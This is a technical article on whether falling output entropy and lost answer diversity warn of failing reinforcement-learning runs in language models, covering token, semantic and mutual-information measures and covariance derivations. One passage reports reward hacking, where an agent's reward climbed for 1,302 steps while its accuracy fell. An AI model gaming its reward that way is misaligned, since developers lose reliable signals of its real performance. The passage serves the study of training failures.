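# Entropy collapse and loss of output diversity as early warnings in neural network training

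## What entropy measures and what would make it a warning

Entropy collapse is a large, lasting fall in the entropy of a neural network's output probabilities during training. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its options. Language model developers see the collapse mostly in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the well-scored answers more likely. As probability concentrates on a few options, answers to the same prompt tend to grow more alike, which is a loss of output diversity. Researchers have proposed using a fall in entropy, which takes almost no compute to log, as an early sign that a run will stall, or that the finished model will overfit its training data or fail on slightly unfamiliar inputs. Such a fall is hard to interpret because entropy also falls when training goes well.

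### From scores to entropy

A language model takes a text as input and computes one score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A sampling program draws the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

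An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of −ln p, which is zero for a certainty and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Shannon entropy, which bears the name of the mathematician Claude Shannon, is the average surprise:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The table below is for a hypothetical vocabulary of four tokens. Its last column is e raised to the entropy, which is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy.

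| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy in nats | Equivalent number of equal options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4.00 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.940 | 2.56 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.18 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the 0.97 row, the favoured token contributes 0.030 nats and each of the others 0.046, so most of the remaining entropy comes from tokens that sampling will hardly ever pick. Scores of 4.575, 0, 0 and 0 produce that row. Doubling all four scores keeps the tokens in the same order but raises the top probability to 0.9997 and lowers the entropy to about 0.003 nats. Entropy can therefore fall fifty-fold without changing which token the model prefers. Developers deliberately rescale scores in the same way when they sample, dividing them by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature flattens the distribution.

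Entropy also does not depend on which token is most likely. A model that puts 0.97 on a wrong answer has the same entropy as one that puts 0.97 on the right answer, provided both spread the remaining 0.03 in the same way.

For a whole language model, entropy usually means token entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over every position in a sample of the model's own answers. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way but calls it policy entropy, since "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed and repaired training runs, computes it in two lines of code. Other quantities are also called entropy, and some are computed from a network's internals rather than its outputs.

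A related measure compares two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. If P is the 0.97 distribution from the table and Q is the uniform one, the divergence is 1.219 nats. Swapping them gives 2.075 nats.

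### How training moves the probabilities

In supervised training, the model receives texts whose continuations are known. The loss at each position is the surprise of the token that comes next, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce it. A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not appear in other data. The usual sign is that training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples, which the optimiser never uses, begins to rise.

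Reinforcement learning needs no reference text to copy. In one variant, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for training language models after pre-training, named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In that work, a verified answer earned a reward of 10 and any other answer earned nothing. The objective then subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy of the starting model, to penalize drifting far from the start.

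Many RLVR runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the current model samples a group of answers, 64 in that paper, and a scorer gives each a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO applies this advantage to every token in the answer, pushing the tokens' probabilities up if it is positive and down if it is negative. For example, if one of four answers is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

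Clipping and a KL penalty both limit the update. Clipping compares a token's new probability with its probability when the answer was sampled. If the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a token with positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for one with negative advantage, the token stops contributing to the update. With ε at 0.2, the value in *Tulu 3*, a rewarded token that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push after it reaches 0.12. *DeepSeekMath* applied the KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. Hao and colleagues leave it out, arguing that training explores more broadly without it.

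GRPO depends directly on variety. If all four answers in the example were right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than related methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on comparison with the other answers to that prompt.

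Variety also matters to how researchers score a finished model. The statistic pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by drawing n answers per problem (200 in their case), counting the c correct ones, and computing the following average over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

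pass@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. For one of the smaller models, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with 100, because a higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be correct.

Two models can have the same pass@1 but gain very different amounts from extra samples. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a test, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% at pass@1, but with ten samples per problem the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Training that turned the first model into the second would not change pass@1.

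A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Earlier studies reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that next-token probabilities are generally well calibrated after pre-training, and that later training significantly degrades this calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared reward schemes on three small models and found that rewarding correctness alone left them the most overconfident. Schemes based on the Brier score, which penalises the gap between confidence and outcome, gave one of the models good calibration. Confidence can therefore exceed accuracy after RLVR, and a developer could not tell from low entropy alone whether this had happened.

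Brittleness is a different fault, in which a model does well in familiar conditions but much worse after a modest change, such as new names and numbers in a word problem. Statistics computed only on familiar inputs can't measure this directly, so any evidence linking entropy to brittleness has to come from experiments that change the inputs.

### Falls that are only learning

An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens spreads its probability almost evenly, so its entropy is about 10.8 nats per token. This entropy falls as the network learns about language. In supervised training, the average loss is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence of the data's distribution from the model's. Training can reduce only the divergence, so the ideal model ends with the same entropy as the data, which is close to zero after "The capital of France is" and well above zero after "Her favourite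 colour is". If the model's entropy falls below that level, it has become more certain than the data warrant.

In RLVR, entropy has no such stopping point. The checker gives the same reward for one correct method repeated a hundred times as for a hundred different correct methods, so a model could lose nearly all its variety and still get the full reward. But the training is meant to produce some concentration. A model that has learned arithmetic should put almost all its probability on 391 when asked for 17 × 23.

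In one of Verma's runs, which trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching, token entropy drifted from about 0.73 towards 0.64. Between steps 500 and 750, the agent's accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one question set and 5.6 on another. Those gains are weak evidence because each set held only around 36 questions. They amount to about three more correct answers on the first set and two on the second, and Verma puts the margin of error at that size at roughly 16 points either way. The run does support the weaker claim that entropy can fall slowly for hundreds of steps without an obvious loss of accuracy.

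*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over trajectories of more than 75 turns of tool use, counts a fall in entropy as collapse only when the decline is sustained and the reward has stopped improving. This definition excludes healthy convergence as long as the reward is still rising. However, the rule cannot give a warning until the reward has flattened, so it detects trouble that has already begun and does not forecast it.

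### The early-warning claim, taken apart

To call a fall in entropy an early warning is to assert four things at once:

- Entropy moves before the failure, and early enough for someone to act.
- It moves because of whatever causes the failure, so that the link survives a change of model, data or training recipe.
- It stays quiet in healthy runs.
- It adds something to the loss, the reward and the validation accuracy, which developers already watch.

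Verma makes the strongest claim about timing. He writes that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks, and that token entropy is the most predictive signal. He suggests intervening when token entropy has stayed under 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps. In an early version of the search agent, token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps while the sampled answers converged and learning stalled. The chapter on that run does not give the step at which learning stopped, so the run shows a gradual fall in entropy but does not establish a lead time.

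*Entropy Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper, proves that collapse is abrupt in one class of mathematical models of feedback, and concludes that entropy-based early warnings cannot work there. Before a gradual transition, a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances and its fluctuations grow, and an observer can measure both changes. In an abrupt transition, such as a first-order transition in physics, the system jumps from one state to another without these signs. The proof applies only to that class of feedback models. Whether a given training run belongs to the class is an empirical question, and a slide that lasts 250 steps looks more like a gradual process than a jump.

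Entropy can be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause the damage, just as a barometer forecasts storms by responding to the pressure drop that brings them. For GRPO, there is a plausible way that low entropy could cause damage. Hao and colleagues argue that low token entropy makes the sampled answers homogeneous, so the model stops finding new solutions and the advantages no longer separate good answers from bad. But the advantages can also vanish for reasons unrelated to entropy. If the prompts are so easy that every answer passes, or so hard that every answer fails, the rewards don't differ either. Verma treats this as a separate fault whose remedy is different data. A developer who saw only the stalled reward could not tell which problem the run had, and raising entropy would do little if the prompts were all too easy.

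False alarms are hard to avoid because healthy runs also lose entropy, and the level at which they settle varies. The stable version of Verma's agent held a token entropy several times higher than the collapsing version had at the start. An alarm that triggers below 0.10 would go off very late in a run that normally sits at 0.7, and it could go off constantly for a model whose answers are nearly deterministic from the start. Verma calls his thresholds starting points and tells readers to measure their own.

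Training reward alone is a poor way to detect problems. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to collect points for good search habits without getting answers right. *Tulu 3* found a milder version of this problem. Rewards on the training questions rose consistently, and scores on the matching tests could rise too, but the average over all evaluations did not always rise with them. Entropy could supplement the reward, but so could KL divergence from the starting model, which is as easy to log. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, models with higher KL divergence typically had lower average scores. Verma's list of symptoms of reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring rule, includes rising KL divergence and a falling score from an independent judge, but does not mention entropy.

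The case for entropy is stronger when accuracy is too coarse to tell checkpoints apart. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) tried to predict which checkpoints would respond badly to reinforcement learning after too much supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The checkpoints' pass@1 scores ranged only from 0.151 to 0.187 on a sample of 128, where the standard error is about 0.033, so accuracy could hardly rank them. The paper instead screened them by their token entropy before reinforcement learning, which ranged from 0.120 to 0.249 nats.

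### Testing an alarm

A test needs a threshold fixed in advance. Given a finished set of training curves, one can nearly always find a threshold that the failed runs crossed and the healthy ones did not, but it may fail to predict the outcome of the next run. The 0.18-nat cut-off in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* came from the paper's own measurements on one model family, so the paper claims generality only for the pattern that lower entropy is followed by worse results.

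The failure needs an equally firm definition, including the training step at which it occurs. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the failure, and it has to exceed the time a remedy takes to work. Waiting for entropy to stay below a floor for ten steps shortens the lead time by ten steps, but it reduces false alarms. An alarm checked at every step has many chances to fire by accident. If the chance is one in a thousand per step and the steps are independent, 63% of healthy runs would set it off within 1,000 steps. Developers therefore have to count false alarms per run.

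How much to trust an alarm depends on the base rate, the share of runs that fail. Suppose that 10% of runs fail, and that an alarm catches 90% of the failures but also fires in 10% of healthy runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 fail and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also fires in 90 of the 900 healthy runs. Half of its 180 alarms are therefore false, even though it correctly classifies 90% of failing runs and 90% of healthy ones. If only 2% of runs failed, the same alarm would catch 18 failures and raise 98 false alarms, so about 84% of its alarms would be false. If half of all runs failed, only 10% of its alarms would be false.

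Whether a 50% share of false alarms is tolerable depends on how the developer responds to them. Reading a few dozen sampled answers takes little time, so it is easily worth doing even if half the alarms are false. Stopping the run is harder to justify. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* calculates that ending a flagged run at step 150 instead of step 400 saves 62.5% of its reinforcement-learning compute, but if the alarm is false, the developer loses 150 good steps and has to start again.

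*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preregistered study of language-model agents, is one of the few published tests that report both detections and false alarms. An alarm rule in the study caught all three held-out collapses, 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. The result is encouraging, but the counts are small. An alarm that catches only half of all collapses would still catch all three one time in eight. One that fires in a fifth of healthy runs would fire in at most one of eleven about a third of the time.

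## Token entropy, varied answers and dependence on the input

Developers who want an early warning of lost diversity first have to choose what to measure. For a single question, they can measure uncertainty about the next token, the whole answer, its meaning or its wording. They can separately measure how much the answers change when the question changes. In the same training run, one of these quantities can fall while another holds steady or rises.

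### Four measures of variety

Token entropy is the next-token entropy averaged over every position in a sample of answers. The model already computes the next-token probabilities, so the entropy at each position is exact, and sampling error comes only from the choice of answers. However, the average can hide uncertainty at an important token. If 49 tokens have an entropy of 0.01 nats and one has four equally likely options, the average is only 0.038. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) therefore uses the highest token entropy in a span of text instead of the mean. Neither version separates uncertainty about what to say from uncertainty about how to phrase it, a problem *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes. If a model puts nearly all its probability on the same answer but splits it between the wordings "Paris" and "It is Paris", the entropy at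 the first token is high.

Whole-response entropy treats each complete answer as one outcome. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so whole-response entropy is the expected sum of the token entropies along an answer. To estimate it, a developer samples several answers and averages −ln p(answer). Counting repeated answers would not work, because two samples will almost never match. At 0.2 nats per token, 500-token answers have a total entropy of 100 nats, equivalent to about 10⁴³ equally likely answers. Whole-response entropy also falls when answers get shorter, even if the entropy per token stays the same. Dividing by length corrects for this but gives a measure close to token entropy.

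Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the measure. Its method samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers share a group if each entails the other, which a separate language model can judge. *HalluScan* (2026) uses a simpler estimate, in which a group's probability is its share of the samples. By this estimate, ten answers that fall into groups of seven, two and one have a semantic entropy of 0.80 nats. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For mathematics, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by their final result, so it needs no judging model.

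The entropy depends on how answers are grouped. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a vector and groups answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. A stricter cut-off would split some groups and raise the entropy even if the model had not changed. Small samples can also miss rarer meanings, and ten answers have a 60% chance of missing one with a probability of 5%. The model's own probabilities, which some estimates use, can be highly sensitive to perturbations of the model, according to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), and training perturbs the model at every step.

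Researchers mostly use semantic entropy to detect hallucinations. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats a low score as consensus and a high one as a sign that the model switches between incompatible answers. But a model that always gives the same answer scores zero whether that answer is right or wrong. Grouping answers by final result also puts every method of computing 17 × 23 = 391 into one group, so the score would not change if the model came to use only one of them.

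Measures of wording need only the text and take little compute, but they count a paraphrase as variety. One common statistic is the share of short word sequences that are distinct across a set of answers. Self-BLEU scores how much each answer overlaps with the others, and edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAGEN-2* that common diversity measures, including entropy, mainly capture variation among answers to the same input and do not test whether the answers depend on that input.

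### Variety within a prompt and between prompts

Information theory has an exact way to separate the two. Let X be a prompt drawn at random and Z the text the model writes in response. The probability of a text given its prompt is p(z|x), and p(z) is the average of that probability over all prompts. The mutual information between prompt and text is the average logarithm of their ratio:

I(X;Z) = average of ln [p(z|x) / p(z)]

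= average of ln p(z|x) − average of ln p(z)

= −H(Z|X) + H(Z)

Rearranging gives

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The marginal entropy H(Z) measures the variety of the texts pooled across all prompts. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) measures the variety that remains once the prompt is fixed. Mutual information measures how much can be inferred from a text about the prompt that produced it. It equals the average KL divergence of each prompt's text distribution from the pooled distribution, so it is never negative.

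Two toy models, each given four equally likely prompts, can have the same marginal entropy of 2 bits but divide it differently between conditional entropy and mutual information. Suppose the first model picks one of four templates at random, whatever the prompt. Each template has probability 1/4 for every prompt and 1/4 overall, so the conditional entropy is 2 bits, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. Suppose the second model gives a different fixed answer to each prompt. Each answer has probability 1 given its prompt and 1/4 overall, so the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The table adds two more models and the names that Wang and colleagues give to the four regimes.

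| How the model answers | Conditional entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Marginal entropy (bits) | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random from four answers specific to the prompt | 2 | 2 | 4 | Diverse reasoning |
| Picks at random from four templates shared by all prompts | 2 | 0 | 2 | Template collapse |
| Gives one fixed answer per prompt | 0 | 2 | 2 | Compressed reasoning |
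| Gives the same answer to every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

Token entropy is a per-token version of conditional entropy, so it cannot distinguish template collapse from diverse reasoning. Measuring the variety of answers pooled across all inputs does not separate template collapse from compressed reasoning. Whether compressed reasoning is a fault depends on the task. It is fine for a pocket calculator, which should always give the same answer to the same input, but GRPO gets no learning signal when all the sampled answers to a prompt are identical.

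The mutual information between prompt and answer can't exceed the entropy of the prompts, which is 2.08 nats for a batch of eight, whereas the conditional entropy of a long answer can be 100 nats or more. Answers could therefore stop depending on the prompt entirely without a noticeable change in total entropy.

### Scoring each trace against every prompt

Wang and colleagues looked for template collapse in agents that reason and act over several turns. They reused the test environments of the first RAGEN study and trained mostly Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for up to 400 iterations. The tasks included arithmetic, web shopping and Sokoban, a puzzle where the agent can push boxes onto targets but not pull them back. Here Z is the reasoning the model writes in one turn, called a trace, and X is everything in its context before that turn.

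Mutual information is impossible to compute exactly for such long texts, so the paper estimates it with a matching test. For each trace in a batch, the model calculates the trace's probability given each prompt in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces that are most probable under their own prompt. If reasoning has turned into a template, each trace is about equally probable under every prompt, and accuracy drops to chance. That is 1.56% with 64 prompts, the paper's example, but 12.5% with the 8-prompt batches used in the main experiments. A continuous version takes the trace's log-probability under its own prompt and subtracts the log of its average probability across all prompts, both per token. This difference approaches zero under template collapse. Wang and colleagues then rescale it by its spread in recent batches.

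The test adds computation, although Wang and colleagues write that it needs no additional model or inference pass. Ordinary training scores a trace only under its own prompt, while matching 128 traces against 8 prompts takes 1,024 scores. Retrieval accuracy also depends on how much the prompts in the batch differ, and a trace that only copied the numbers from its prompt would be easy to match. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the proxies as exact mutual information.

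In the training curves that illustrate template collapse, retrieval accuracy fell before the success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Entropy also spiked as retrieval accuracy fell, although Wang and colleagues call the failure invisible to entropy. An alarm for unusual movement in either direction might therefore have caught the failure, though one set only for falling entropy would have missed it. Reasoning also grew shorter in all eight settings where they tracked its length, including a Sokoban run that used their remedy, so length alone does not distinguish treated runs from untreated ones.

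They then compared runs that differed in how strongly training rewarded entropy, penalised KL divergence or filtered prompts. They computed the Spearman correlation between each measure and task success. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The best mutual-information proxy had a correlation of +0.39. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so runs with higher entropy tended to do slightly worse.

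### Low reward variance and the filtering remedy

The paper traces template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. The training objective has a task term, which uses the advantages, and two regularisation terms, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which do not. The entropy bonus rewards the model for staying uncertain. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the task term's gradient for a given prompt is at most proportional to the square root of the reward variance, so the gradient almost disappears when the variance is close to zero. The gradients from the regularisation terms do not shrink in this way, and they do not depend on which reasoning earned more reward.

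The decomposition explains how an entropy bonus could do harm. The bonus raises conditional entropy directly, and mutual information falls if the marginal entropy does not rise as much. In the toy case, suppose the model with one fixed answer per prompt can give only those four answers. Its marginal entropy is already at the maximum of 2 bits, so each bit of added conditional entropy lowers mutual information by at least one bit.

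Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, four answers with rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 get exactly the same advantages as four with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A difference that may be pure noise therefore produces a full-sized update.

To test this account, Wang and colleagues sorted Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate run on each quarter. From the highest variance to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the mutual-information proxy fell from 0.95 to 0.73. Entropy did not follow this order. These results are good evidence that prompts with low variance teach the model less and leave its reasoning less tied to the input. They are weaker evidence that regularisation causes the drift, because a run with hardly any reward differences to learn from would do badly whether or not regularisation was the cause. The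 appendix also reports that the mutual-information proxies stayed stable in runs with entropy or KL regularisation and degraded in the unfiltered baseline, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

The remedy, called SNR-Aware Filtering (for signal-to-noise ratio), skips the uninformative prompts. At each iteration it ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, usually 90%. If eight prompts had variances of 6, 3, 0.6, 0.4 and four zeros, the model would train on only the first two. In one Sokoban experiment the filter kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8. Filtering doesn't reduce the computation needed for sampling, but it shortened each training step by 26 to 41% because fewer answers entered the update.

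The main baseline used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that estimates advantages with a second network instead of a group comparison. Filtering raised its peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ground. It added 0.6 points in one mathematics task and nothing in another, where the baseline was already above 90%. The average over tasks rose in all eleven combinations of model, algorithm and input type. Of the 40 individual comparisons, 30 improved, 2 did not change and 8 got worse, by at most 3 points.

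Many of the small differences are within the noise, because a success rate near 50% measured on 512 validation prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Results also vary between experiments in the paper. With the same 3-billion-parameter model, filtered Sokoban runs peaked at 23.6% to 38%, compared with 12.9% to 17% for comparable unfiltered runs. This is good evidence that filtering helps on Sokoban, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

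The filter can also fail. On FrozenLake with GRPO, where all prompts had similar reward variance, it discarded useful data, and in one setting success dropped by 5 points. When Wang and colleagues made the game's movements more random, the filter kept its advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80 to 100%, where differences in reward mostly reflected luck.

### What a correlation of 0.39 is worth

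A correlation of 0.39 means that the proxy accounts for about 15% of the variation in how the runs rank. If the two quantities are jointly normal, the run with the higher proxy is the better one in 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. An alarm that flagged the lowest tenth of runs on the proxy would catch about 27% of the worst-performing tenth, and about 73% of its alarms would be false. The proxy is a better predictor than entropy, but far too weak to justify stopping a run.

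The figure is also uncertain, because the paper does not report how many runs were compared. A 95% confidence interval would be about −0.06 to 0.71 with 20 runs, and 0.21 to 0.54 with 100.

The paper's own ablation results, which cover twelve distinct filtering set-ups on Sokoban, contain exceptions. The run with the highest retrieval accuracy, 0.91, never exceeded 16% success and at some point fell below 1%. The most successful run reached 45% with the lowest retrieval accuracy, 0.36. Across all twelve runs, the rank correlation between retrieval accuracy and peak success is −0.16. Twelve runs are too few to show that the true relationship is negative, but a single threshold on retrieval accuracy would have misjudged several of them.

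A correlation across runs also doesn't establish timing. Wang and colleagues base their claim that mutual information falls first on training curves, and they give no threshold, lead time in steps or count of false alarms. The proxy therefore looks more useful for diagnosis than for early warning. If a run has stalled while its entropy is still high, retrieval accuracy close to chance would suggest that the model is producing templates.

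Reward variance may be a better alarm, and it requires almost no extra computation because training already computes the rewards. In the same experiments, its correlation with task reward was 0.63. Part of that correlation is built in, because solving a Sokoban puzzle earns a bonus of 10 points, so rewards vary widely only if some attempts succeed. Still, Wang and colleagues used reward variance in their stopping rule. They ended a run if the variance stayed below 10% of its initial level for five iterations in a row, or if validation success stayed below 1% for five evaluations.

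### Varied code, repeated ideas

Measures of wording failed in a similar way in a study of automated research. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines loops in which a language model proposes a change to a training pipeline's code, a program runs the result, and the loop keeps the change if a chosen score improves. The proposed edits become less varied, but this is not collapse during training because the model's weights never change. He, Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the model's preference for familiar edits, an acceptance rule that favours small, reliable gains, and a history of accepted edits that the model reads before proposing another.

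Surface diversity was the average edit distance between the last 20 accepted changes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Method entropy was the entropy over nine categories of change, such as optimiser settings, architecture and data. In a loop that tuned a small model to follow instructions, surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, but method entropy fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats between iterations 30 and 300, equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common categories to 3.3. On another task, 74% of the changes accepted by iteration 200 adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser, often by trivial amounts, such as lengthening the warm-up from 200 to 220 steps.

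The choice of categories does not appear to explain this result by itself. Entropy also fell, from 1.72 to 1.21 nats, in a sample of 300 edits labelled by three people, and it fell with coarser, finer and randomly redrawn categories. Raising the proposing model's temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 only increased the final entropy from 1.18 to 1.24 nats, so more randomness in the tokens added little variety to the methods.

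As the methods narrowed, the gap between the gain on the loop's own score and the gain on separate tests grew from about 0.05 at iteration 60 to 0.17 at iteration 300. The gap widened almost as soon as entropy fell, so entropy gave little early warning. Entropy could still be useful where separate tests are expensive, since measuring it requires only descriptions of the edits. In a single run of 1,000 iterations, entropy kept falling, to 0.94 nats, and only 31% of the gain carried over to the separate tests.

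He and colleagues also tested whether restoring variety helps. They favoured rare categories and rejected proposals whose descriptions closely resembled recent ones, without using any outside test score. Averaged across four tasks, the share of the gain that carried over rose from 44% to 71%. But narrowing was probably not the only cause of the gap. Undoing changes whenever a separate test showed a large gap raised the share to 67%, even though the number of distinct kinds of edit still fell by 55%, compared with 68% in the untreated loop.

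## Why reinforcement learning lowers token entropy

Unlike the automated research loops, where the model's weights never changed, reinforcement learning changes the weights at every update, and token entropy usually falls during training. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. In all their runs, token entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. They fit a formula that links entropy to test performance, and they explain that an update lowers entropy when the options the model already favours tend to score above average.

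### From scores to a covariance

Consider one position in an answer, where the model chooses among actions (here, tokens) with scores zₐ and probabilities πₐ. If training slightly raises the score of one action, the softmax function increases that action's probability and shrinks all the others in proportion. Differentiating the entropy H gives

∂H/∂zₐ = −πₐ (ln πₐ + H)

The bracket compares the action's surprise, −ln πₐ, with the average surprise, H. It is positive when the action is less surprising than average, so raising its score lowers entropy. Raising the score of an action that is more surprising than average increases entropy.

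An update changes all the scores at once, and for small steps the effects add up:

ΔH ≈ −Σₐ πₐ (ln πₐ + H) Δzₐ = −Cov(ln π, Δz)

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, here with each action weighted by its probability. The second equality holds because the mean of ln π is −H.

The remaining step is to replace Δz with the change that training makes, which depends on the algorithm. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far it moves the probabilities. In the simplest setting it multiplies each probability by exp(ηAₐ), where η is the step size and Aₐ the action's advantage, and then rescales the results to sum to one. This amounts to adding ηAₐ to each score, so

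ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π, A)

The vanilla policy gradient follows the slope of the expected reward with respect to the scores themselves. It changes each score by ηπₐAₐ, so rare actions move less for the same advantage:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π, πA)

Cui and colleagues adapted the derivation from earlier work by Jiacai Liu. Both results assume a "tabular" model, which has a separate adjustable score for every action in every context. In a real network, the same weights produce all the scores.

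### Two actions, worked through

Suppose a model picks the right action with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.1, and that only the right one earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. The average advantage is zero, which leaves a simple sum for the covariance:

Cov(ln π, A) = 0.9 × (−0.105) × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−2.303) × (−0.9) = 0.198

With a step size of 0.1, the natural-gradient formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.0198 nats. The exact update multiplies 0.9 by exp(0.01) and 0.1 by exp(−0.09), then rescales the results to give probabilities of 0.9086 and 0.0914. This lowers entropy from 0.3251 to 0.3057 nats, a drop of 0.0194, which is close to the prediction. For the same step size, the vanilla formula predicts a drop of only 0.0036 nats.

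Now suppose the rare action is the right one. The advantages become −0.1 and +0.9, the covariance changes sign, and the natural-gradient formula predicts that entropy will rise by 0.0198 nats. Direct calculation gives 0.0201. Rewarding a rare action therefore raises entropy at first. Each step narrows the gap between the two scores by 0.1, so after about 22 steps the actions are equally likely and entropy peaks at 0.693 nats. After that, the rewarded action is the more likely one, and the same reward lowers entropy.

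The example also explains the shape of the curves that Cui and colleagues observed. When the favoured action is the right one and has probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p) ln[p/(1 − p)], which equals 0.198 at p = 0.9, 0.045 at 0.99 and 0.007 at 0.999. So entropy falls more slowly as it approaches zero, even though the gap between the scores keeps widening at the same rate. Training can therefore still be sharpening the distribution when the entropy curve is flat near zero.

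### The covariance in real runs

To test the formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without clipping, treated each complete answer as one action, and calculated the covariance within each group of answers. The covariance was large while token entropy was falling fast, settled at a lower level as the fall slowed, and stayed positive throughout. They write in the abstract that the covariance and the change in entropy "matched exactly", but they describe the plotted curves only as showing similar trends.

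A positive covariance means that the model's more probable answers tend to score better. Cui and colleagues interpret the high early values as a sign that the model's confidence is well founded. The covariance was also higher on easier prompts. Entropy should therefore fall fastest when the model is already mostly right and is assigning more probability to its correct answers, so a steep fall early in a run is poor evidence of trouble.

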